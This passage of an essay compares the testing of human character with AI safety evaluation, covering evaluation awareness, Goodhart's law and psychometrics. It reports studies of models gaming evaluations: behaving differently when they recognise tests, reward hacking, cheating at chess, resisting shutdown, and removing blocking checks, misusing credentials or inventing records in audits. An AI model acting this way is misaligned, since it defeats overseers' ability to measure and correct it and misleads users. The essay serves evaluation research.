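People can also change after the test, when they learn the results. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" in which people learn how experts classify them and behave differently, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Krause describes a similar effect of published research. People with a "Type A" personality may read that they are prone to heart attacks, reduce their stress and so have fewer heart attacks than the study predicted, even if the study was right when it came out.

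The direction of the change is hard to predict. A girl who learns that her honesty score is in the lowest tenth of her class may resolve to do better, or may decide she has no reputation left to protect. Either way, a researcher who wants to use her score next year needs to know what she was told.

Something similar may happen to models, because their training text can include descriptions of safety tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and others suggesting that knowledge about evaluations may make models behave more safely even when they never mention being tested. If a model also behaves more safely in ordinary use, it has changed for the better, as Ana did, but if it improves only in situations that resemble a test, it is like Carl.

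### Tests of virtue with something at stake

Virtue is especially vulnerable to high stakes because it requires acting for the right reasons. Curren and Kotzee want schools to measure virtue but oppose high-stakes tests of it. Suppose a university starts reserving places for generous applicants and measures generosity by hours of volunteering. A boy who has already helped at a food bank for two years then has a second reason to go. One objection is that the university can no longer tell whether he goes to help the hungry or to get a place. A stronger objection is that the reward may gradually replace his original motive, so that he stops going once he has his place.

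The stronger objection is a prediction that could be false. Aristotle thought that people become generous by doing generous things, and a girl who first goes to the food bank for her application may come to care about the people she meets there. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how long similar volunteers continue after the admissions decision, some with a place at stake and some without. Either way, volunteer hours stop giving the university good evidence of generosity once every ambitious applicant starts accumulating them to get in.

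### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it sees no sign of a test and never when it sees one. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is:

0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% = 5%

If the next version recognises 90% of the tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer would see an 80% improvement, although the model's conduct outside tests hadn't improved.

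More generally, if a model recognises a share r of the tests, misbehaves at rate t in those and at rate u in the others, then:

measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × u

A developer who knew r and t could calculate u, the rate she most wants to know, but she usually knows neither. If she assumed that t was zero and that the model recognised only the 6% of tests that its output identified as tests, she would correct the 5% to about 5.3%, although the true figure was 10%.

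Developers and outside researchers have tried to estimate r in several ways. One is to count how often a model says that it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. In the system card for Sonnet 5, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic described the rate as significantly higher than in its earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

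A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes on the internal activity of six open models. In every model, the probes distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance, but no model showed signs of awareness in more than about 6% of its written answers. The probes also hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Even where the probes found information that separated tests from real conversations, the models may not have used it.

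Anthropic now also has an investigator examine its own models' internal activity during each audit, and a judge score whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, which is like reporting r in the formula without t or u.

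Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The newest model from each of three companies did best in its family. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. The models also judged real conversations with Claude less test-like than those with other models, so the choice of transcripts can change which model looks most aware.

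### Which way does recognition push the score?

The example assumed that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found this in four open models tested in English and five Indian languages. Telling a model that it was in a scored safety test raised its refusal of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average. Telling it that the company kept logs to improve its service raised refusals by only 2.5 points, so being watched mattered less than being tested for safety. Refusals of harmless requests rose too, by 3.9 points.

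Garg and her colleagues told the models about the test, so their result doesn't show how often models recognise one without being told. Studies disagree about how much test awareness affects behaviour when models state it unprompted. Bharadwaj summarises research by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models state this awareness more often and that it inflates their measured safety. A 2026 study by Knecht and others, which Garg and colleagues cite, found only a limited effect on behaviour.

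OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones, the models wrote that they were being tested.

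The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. Still, a developer can't assume that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour and lower every score.

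### Training on the score

A developer who measures a model's honesty will want to improve it, and the quickest way is to train the model on the measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose a developer notices that honest models admit uncertainty, so she counts how often a model says "I'm not sure". Her model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong:

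| | Says "I'm not sure" when wrong | Says it when right | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 of 20 | 5 of 80 | 20 |
| After training | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 95 |

Before training, 15 of the 20 expressions of doubt came with wrong answers, so a user who heard one had good reason to check. Training then rewarded the phrase, and the score rose from 20 to 95, but only 19 of those 95 expressions of doubt came with wrong answers. That is 20%, the same as the share of wrong answers overall, so the user can no longer use the phrase to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong. The developer was right about the original connection between doubt and honesty, but her training broke it because saying the phrase every time was easier to learn than knowing when to say it.

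Choosing between finished models by their scores is usually less damaging than training on the score. If she had built ten models without using the measure and released the highest scorer, the score would still have carried some information, though part of the winner's lead would probably have come from luck or a habit of hedging. If she keeps the winner, makes variations of it and selects again over many rounds, selection starts to work like training.

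Institutions do this to people as well. The Hedgehog Review, drawing on the sociologist Michael Power's work on the spread of formal auditing, argues that auditors of complex activities first have to find some feature they can count, and that organisations then rearrange themselves to do well on it. The feature is often crude. For example, a school that has to report on kindness may count its assemblies about kindness.

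Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. The security company Gray Swan measured this in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest a developer's choices matter. But the rate of reward hacking is itself a score, and a low rate will mean less if companies start training their models on Gray Swan's scenarios.

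### Using the results to decide on a release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though the measurements are imperfect. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes how Anthropic combined scores with judgment to assess whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Specialists worked on scientific problems with the model, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that similar reports would have taken 15 working days to produce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the evaluators wrote that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

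Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high the number would have had to be to change it. This is a fair complaint, because a company that sets no limit in advance can always call the latest number acceptable. But a fixed limit would give the company a target to stay just below.

That assessment concerned what the model can do. Assessing how a model tends to behave depends even more on judgment. *Claude Opus 4.8*, also by thezvi, reports that Opus 4.8 said it was being tested more often than other recent models did, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic concluded that the Petri result was wrong, and rated the overall alignment risk "very low". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's candour but finds some verdicts more confident than the methods warrant, partly because most of the evaluators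 were models from the same family and could share Opus 4.8's blind spots.

Test results can also stop a release, for example if a developer finds in internal tests that a new model doesn't reliably stay within what its users have authorised.

Failing such a test is usually stronger evidence than passing it. A model that exceeds its authority in a test has shown that it will do so in at least some circumstances, while one that stays within it may have recognised the test. Hsu and Arnesen's study shows that a failure can also mislead, if the model misunderstood what the test was for. Even so, it is reasonable to require less evidence for delaying a release than for going ahead, because a needless delay loses a company money and customers, while releasing a model that ignores its limits could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

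### What testers can do about it

Making tests more realistic may not stop models from recognising them. OpenAI has built simulations from anonymised real conversations, but models can still notice inconsistencies in the simulated replies from software tools. Later models may also recognise a setting that convinced earlier ones. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that implausible tasks give a test away more than unrealistic settings do. For example, a perfect copy of an office email system won't disguise a test in which an email asks an accounting program to decide whether to blackmail the director.

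Testers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. One method is activation steering, in which researchers add or subtract a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a particular kind of label to its computer code more often during tests than in ordinary use. Steering made the model write code in tests as it did in ordinary use. Because the researchers had trained the habit themselves, they could check that steering worked, but a hidden tendency to deceive might not respond the same way.

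The results for Sonnet 4.5 are harder to interpret. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed the model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. It may have behaved well before because it recognised the tests. But suppressing these features may also have made it worse at noticing real wrongdoing, which would make it misbehave for a different reason. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same features on tasks that don't resemble tests. If the model misbehaved more there too, the suppression must have done more than stop it from recognising tests.

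Outside researchers usually can't steer the leading commercial models because they have no access to the models' internal activity. They also often can't read all of the models' reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this hidden reasoning as one reason why counts of stated awareness are only a lower bound. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model stated its awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

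Developers can avoid some of these problems by watching what models do in real use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and in use, and also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records without telling the user. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, which is too late if the failure is serious. Users may also object to a company reading their conversations, and a model can learn to recognise monitoring as it learned to recognise tests.

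In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this, its awareness of being tested wouldn't distort the results. To find out whether Claude does, Anthropic would have to compare how it behaves in cases it thinks are tests with how it behaves in similar cases it thinks are real.

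## Where does the comparison between people and AI systems hold, and where does it fail?

Anthropic can investigate whether Claude behaves the same way in tests and in real use by giving it one request thousands of times, each time in a new conversation, and examining its internal activity while it answers. Psychologists can't do this with people, but they usually know who is answering their questions, which is often unclear with a language model.

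### Asking Mr Brown again

In their 1968 textbook, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick used a thought experiment by Paul Lazarsfeld to explain the imagined repeated measurements that define a person's true score. A researcher asks Mr Brown many times whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erasing his memory of the question after each answer. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The share of yes answers estimates his probability of saying yes.

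*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains why Mr Brown needs the brainwashing. Real people learn, get tired and become familiar with a test, so their later answers depend on their earlier ones. A psychologist who asks Mr Brown the same question every morning therefore can't treat his answers as independent, as an astronomer reasonably can with repeated measurements of a star's position.

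With a language model, the researcher only has to open a new chat, as long as the model keeps no notes from earlier chats and the developer doesn't change it in the meantime. Suppose a model says yes 700 times out of 1,000. Its estimated rate is 0.70, and the standard error, which indicates how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The true rate is therefore probably between 0.67 and 0.73. No psychologist has ever known one person's probability of giving an answer this precisely.

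But the figure applies only to that prompt. Suppose the researcher tries ten wordings of the question, and the rates average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error for her estimate of how the model answers the question in general is 0.20 / √10, or about 0.063, more than four times as large. To reduce it, she would need to try more wordings, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between them, and asking each one another 10,000 times would hardly help.

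Johnson (2026) goes further in *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that prompts help to create what they are supposed to measure, because a model contains no fixed answers to find. In one of her examples, Google's LaMDA gave different answers in 2022 to questions about family that used the words "important", "not important" or "unimportant". But Mr Brown had no fixed answer either. A rate of 0.70 for one wording still describes how the model responds to that wording, and other researchers can check it. Johnson's argument is a good reason always to report the prompt with the 0.70.

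A thousand answers from one model are also very different from the answers of a thousand people. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) compared repeated runs of GPT-3.5 with the human participants in 14 studies. In six of the studies, the runs gave almost identical answers to a central question on which people had varied widely. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but the distinction between one respondent and many applies to any model. If 700 out of 1,000 people say yes, the public is divided even though each person may be certain, whereas a model that says yes in 700 out of 1,000 runs is a single respondent answering inconsistently.

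### One person and many people

Suppose Ana types 80 words a minute and makes 2 errors a page, while Ben types 40 and makes 8. When either of them types 10 words a minute faster than usual, they make 2 more errors a page. An employer who only compared the two might tell Ben to speed up, and he would make more errors. *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* (2019) works through data with this pattern, in which errors fall by 1.6 for each extra unit of a typist's average speed and rise by 1.4 for each unit that a typist goes above her own average.

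Character could work the same way. People who make many promises may keep a larger share of them than people who make few, because reliable people take on more. Yet the same person may break a larger share of her promises in months when she makes too many.

*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) explains that the Big Five personality traits describe how people differ from one another and needn't describe how any one person changes from day to day. The paper cites simulations in which every member of a population varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a one-dimensional model fitted the differences between members well enough. So psychologists could find one scale of honesty across a population even if several unrelated things made each person more or less honest.

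The psychologist Peter Molenaar applied theorems about "ergodic" processes, from physics and mathematics, to psychology. In an ergodic process, studying many people once gives the same averages, spreads and correlations as studying one person many times. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that these statistics must stay constant over time and be the same for everyone. People develop and differ, so they hardly ever meet both conditions. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* that psychologists who want to understand individuals have to study variation within each person.

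Molenaar's argument shows that a finding about a group may not describe its members, but not how often this happens. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, describes a study by Fisher and others that examined this question in six samples. Scores varied up to four times as much within individuals as between them. Fear and avoidance always went together across people, but the results within people were more mixed. One subgroup showed no connection, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it. *Statistics is not measurement* overstates the case in calling differences between people uninformative about variation within a person, because the group result was a reasonable first guess about many individuals, though wrong about some.

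James Lamiell thinks that statistics about populations aren't psychology. In *Further Critical Reflections on the Notion of a "Population Psychology"* (Lamiell, 2024), he calls them "psycho-demography" and says they provide knowledge of "no one". In his view, they don't give probabilities for individuals either. If 20% of applicants with low honesty scores later steal, this does not mean that Ben, who has a low score, has a 20% risk of stealing. Lamiell was answering Lundh's *Person, Population, Mechanism. A Rejoinder to Critics*, which defends some population research as part of psychology but agrees that it isn't designed to provide knowledge about individuals. An employer who hires hundreds of people can use the 20% to predict her losses, but she would be wrong to treat it as a description of Ben, who may be someone who would never steal.

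Language models are easier to study than people in this respect. A thousand copies of one version, given the same prompt and no memory, meet both of Molenaar's conditions, so a researcher can learn about one copy by studying the others. She can also test that version in thousands of different situations to see how its behaviour varies, without comparing it with any other model.

### Why related models make a poor population

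Researchers who do compare models often treat a list of them as psychologists treat a sample of people. But many models on such a list are variants of one another, and even rival companies train on much of the same text. Suppose a researcher tests 56 models, from eight families of seven, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8. A standard formula gives the number of unrelated models that would provide as much information about the average:

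56 / (1 + (7 − 1) × 0.8) ≈ 9.7

A researcher may test 56 models but learn only about as much as she would from ten. It is also unclear what population those models represent. A psychologist can use a sample of adults in France to estimate something about all adults there. The population of language models depends on what companies have chosen to release, and it changes every month.

A model's standardised score depends on which other models are tested. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents this kind of score as an advantage of psychometrics, where an ability estimate of 1.6 can mean 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models tested. Suppose ten models average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and one of them has 66 points, which gives it a standardised score of 1.6. If someone adds ten variants of a weak model,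 each with 30 points, the average falls to 40 and the standard deviation rises to about 12.2. The same 66 points now give a standardised score of 2.1, although the model hasn't changed.

Molenaar's argument applies to models too. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for most of the differences between the models. These factors are a useful summary of how the models differ, but they don't show that any one model contains three separate abilities.

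### Which system does the score describe?

A psychologist who tests Ana knows that the same woman will go home afterwards. A researcher who tests a hotel's booking assistant for honesty could be measuring at least four things:

| What is measured | What it includes | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every character the model can play, under any instructions | A company deciding whether to let anyone download the model |
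| The trained character | How the model behaves when nobody assigns it a role | The developer who trained it |
| A prompted role | The model under the hotel's instructions | The manager who wrote them |
| The deployed agent | The model with its instructions, tools, stored notes and any checks on its actions | The hotel and its guests |

The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted, are the same in all four rows, but the scores may differ. The assistant might be honest by default, lie when the manager tells it to fill rooms at any cost, and still do little harm because a separate program checks every email. A researcher who reports that "the model" is 90% honest has to specify which of the four she tested.

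In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) doubt that a model has a character of its own beneath the roles it plays. They compare the model to a skilled actor, whose behaviour on stage doesn't show how he will behave offstage.

Comparing a model to an actor is fair, but it assumes that the actor has a life off stage. A man playing a gangster, for example, stops acting when the fire alarm rings. Whether a model has anything similar is partly an empirical question. Researchers could give a model a hundred roles and look for things it does in all of them, such as refusing to help someone poison a neighbour. Behaviour that appeared in every role would be a better candidate for the model's own character than its answers to a questionnaire. People also behave differently as judges, friends and parents, so a model's character needn't be identical in every role. But a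 person remembers in one role what she did in another, and other people hold her responsible for all of it.

### Reading and changing a trait inside the model

Researchers can look for a trait inside a model by comparing its internal activity in two sets of conversations, such as 200 in which it admits a mistake and 200 in which it hides one. The average difference in activity is a pattern whose strength they can measure just before the model answers a new question. They can also strengthen or weaken the pattern with activation steering.

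Steering could help to show that honesty causes a score, as Borsboom's account of validity requires. Psychologists can't turn a person's honesty down and leave everything else alone, so they have to infer the cause from how people already differ. Suppose a model rates itself 4.5 out of 5 on "I admit my mistakes" and hides 10 mistakes in 100 tasks. Researchers then weaken the pattern, with one of these invented results:

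| | Self-rating | Mistakes hidden in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.5 | 10 |
| Result 1 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Result 2 | 4.5 | 40 |
| Result 3 | 2.5 | 10 |

In the first result, the questionnaire answers and the conduct both depend on something the researchers changed, as a valid test requires. In the second, the model's conduct gets worse, but its self-rating doesn't reflect this. In the third, the pattern affects only how the model describes itself.

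Even the first result wouldn't settle whether the pattern is honesty. Weakening the pattern might make the model play a villain who hides mistakes and admits to hiding them. It might also damage the model's ability to notice mistakes. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 left a similar doubt. Researchers would have to check that the model still finds mistakes when they ask it to, and that it doesn't become cruel or careless in unrelated tasks.

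Freiesleben doubts that researchers can yet find anything as broad as reasoning inside a model, and honesty may be just as broad. One internal pattern might control whether a model admits mistakes, and another whether it flatters people. Researchers could then validate a test of each pattern without finding a single trait of honesty. They would still have established more about the model than psychologists can establish about a person from a questionnaire.

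### A character written in advance

AI developers write down the character they intend their systems to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Ana has no such specification. Her parents may have hoped she would become a doctor, but she isn't defective because she became a plumber.

A document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave gives researchers a standard that they don't have for people. Suppose it requires the model to tell users whenever it has skipped part of a task. If the model skips something in 200 tasks and says so in 180 of them, it conforms in 90% of those cases. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on this figure, and the developer can't easily complain that the researchers misunderstood what it meant by honesty.

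A model's conformity to its developer's document is harder to score where following the document requires judgment. Two readers may agree that a reply should be "considerate" but disagree about whether a particular blunt reply was considerate. The model may also have learned the document during training, so a questionnaire based on it could test only whether the model can repeat its developer's wishes. Researchers would have to look at how the model behaves.

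A model can also conform perfectly to a bad standard. A company could specify that its assistant should frighten people into paying their debts, and a model that followed this specification more closely would do more harm. We sometimes admire people who refuse to become what others intended, such as a boy from a family of thieves who won't steal. But a model that departed from its specification because the specification was wrong would get a lower conformity score, and a developer who looked only at the score would train the behaviour away.

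### What a life supplies

By the time Ana is 50, her friends have seen her in circumstances that no test would include. She once told her employer about an accounting error she had made and lost a promotion over it. The loss matters as evidence, because someone who is honest only when it is easy would have kept quiet. Her friends also know what she did after she lied, whether she was ashamed, and whether she lied less afterwards.

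A model has no promotion to lose. Researchers can describe a bad consequence to it, as Zhou and Ackerman did when they described a sponsor, but they don't know whether it treats the consequence as real or whether anything matters to it in the way that a career matters to Ana. A model without memory of earlier conversations can't learn from a lie it told in one of them. Its record may also soon be out of date, because its developer can replace it within months with a version that may behave differently.

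A model's record, though, is far larger than a person's. If Ana had one good opportunity to lie every day for 50 years, she would have about 18,000. A popular model may have more than that in an hour. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would probably never show in Ana's life, but it would appear about ten times in a million conversations with the model. Developers can therefore find rare faults in a model that nobody could find in a person. They also have more reason to look, because a fault that would be harmless in one person could affect thousands of users.

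### Lessons from Washoe and Nim

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many researchers took such moments as evidence that apes could learn language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped so too, until he analysed recordings of his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that one "sentence" of 16 signs only repeated a request for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

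Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, have repeated these mistakes. They say these researchers have relied on anecdotes, left out control conditions, lacked a clear theory and described models in terms that the results don't justify. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker from the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out computers. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

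The most useful suggestion from Summerfield and colleagues is to add a harmless control to experiments on shutdown. In some of these experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. When it sometimes keeps working, they report that it resists being shut down. In the control, they would tell the model to recommend dessert A and also tell it that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as much over the desserts, the shutdown result shows only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. If it wavers much more over being shut down, that inconsistency doesn't fully explain the result.

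Critics of the research on AI scheming don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they accept some of the results. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, which the critics agree is frequent cheating. Their criticisms also concern research published by mid-2025. OpenAI's later audits found invented records that didn't come from stories researchers had written to tempt a model. It may still be unclear whether a model that invents a record intends to deceive anyone, but the user has a false record either way, and the developer has to prevent that before settling the question of intent.

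The comparison with apes also fails because researchers can repeat the same situation with a model, which makes poor methods harder to excuse. Nobody could repeat the chimpanzee Washoe's first sight of a swan, but a researcher who sees a model do something striking can restore the exact conversation, remove the sentence that might have prompted the behavior and run the edited version 1,000 times.

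### What psychology can lend

Wang and colleagues want AI researchers to borrow the methods of psychometrics without assuming that models have human traits. Benchmarks cover particular tasks, but people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. If researchers could measure the few constructs that underlie many tasks, they could predict how a model would do on a new one. But they would have to identify those constructs anew for AI systems. For example, psychologists treat fast thinking as a sign of intelligence in people, but small models usually run faster than large ones without being more capable.

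Item response theory, a method borrowed from human testing, is already useful for AI systems. In this theory, more able test-takers are more likely to get a good question right. Zhuang and colleagues describe how researchers searched a reading test for AI systems for questions that more able systems were less likely to get right. The worst of them asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and the official answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. The researchers could find this doubtful question without assuming anything about the systems' minds.

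The same method could fail on a test of honesty. Researchers using it judge each question by how well its results match those of the other questions. If most of the questions reward a model for sounding honest, results on the one question that detects a real lie will differ from the rest, and researchers may throw that question out as faulty. To avoid this, they need an idea of honesty that doesn't come from the test.

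Freiesleben wants researchers to set out a theory, in the form of a network of expected relations, before they write a benchmark. His example is reasoning, which in the leading theory of human abilities covers tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers or completing a syllogism. The theory predicts that people who reason well also tend to have a good working memory, and that reasoning is largely independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into scores for the broader abilities, and check whether those scores are related across models as the theory predicts.

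Some studies suggest that language models are strong at reasoning but weak in working memory, which doesn't fit how these abilities are related in people. Either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers are still learning to build them well. This is sensible for now, but if researchers always did this, they would never discover that an attribute is organised differently in models.

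His proposal would improve on most current benchmarks, whose makers often start writing questions before they have decided what else a high score should predict. Its weakness is that it relies on correlations across a leaderboard of related models. A developer can instead test a network within a single model. She could train one copy to admit when it doesn't know something and leave another unchanged. If honesty is one trait in this model, the trained copy should also report more of its failed steps and correct more users who are pleased with a wrong answer, while its vocabulary stays the same. If only the trained behaviour changes, she has found a habit of admitting ignorance and should name the score accordingly.
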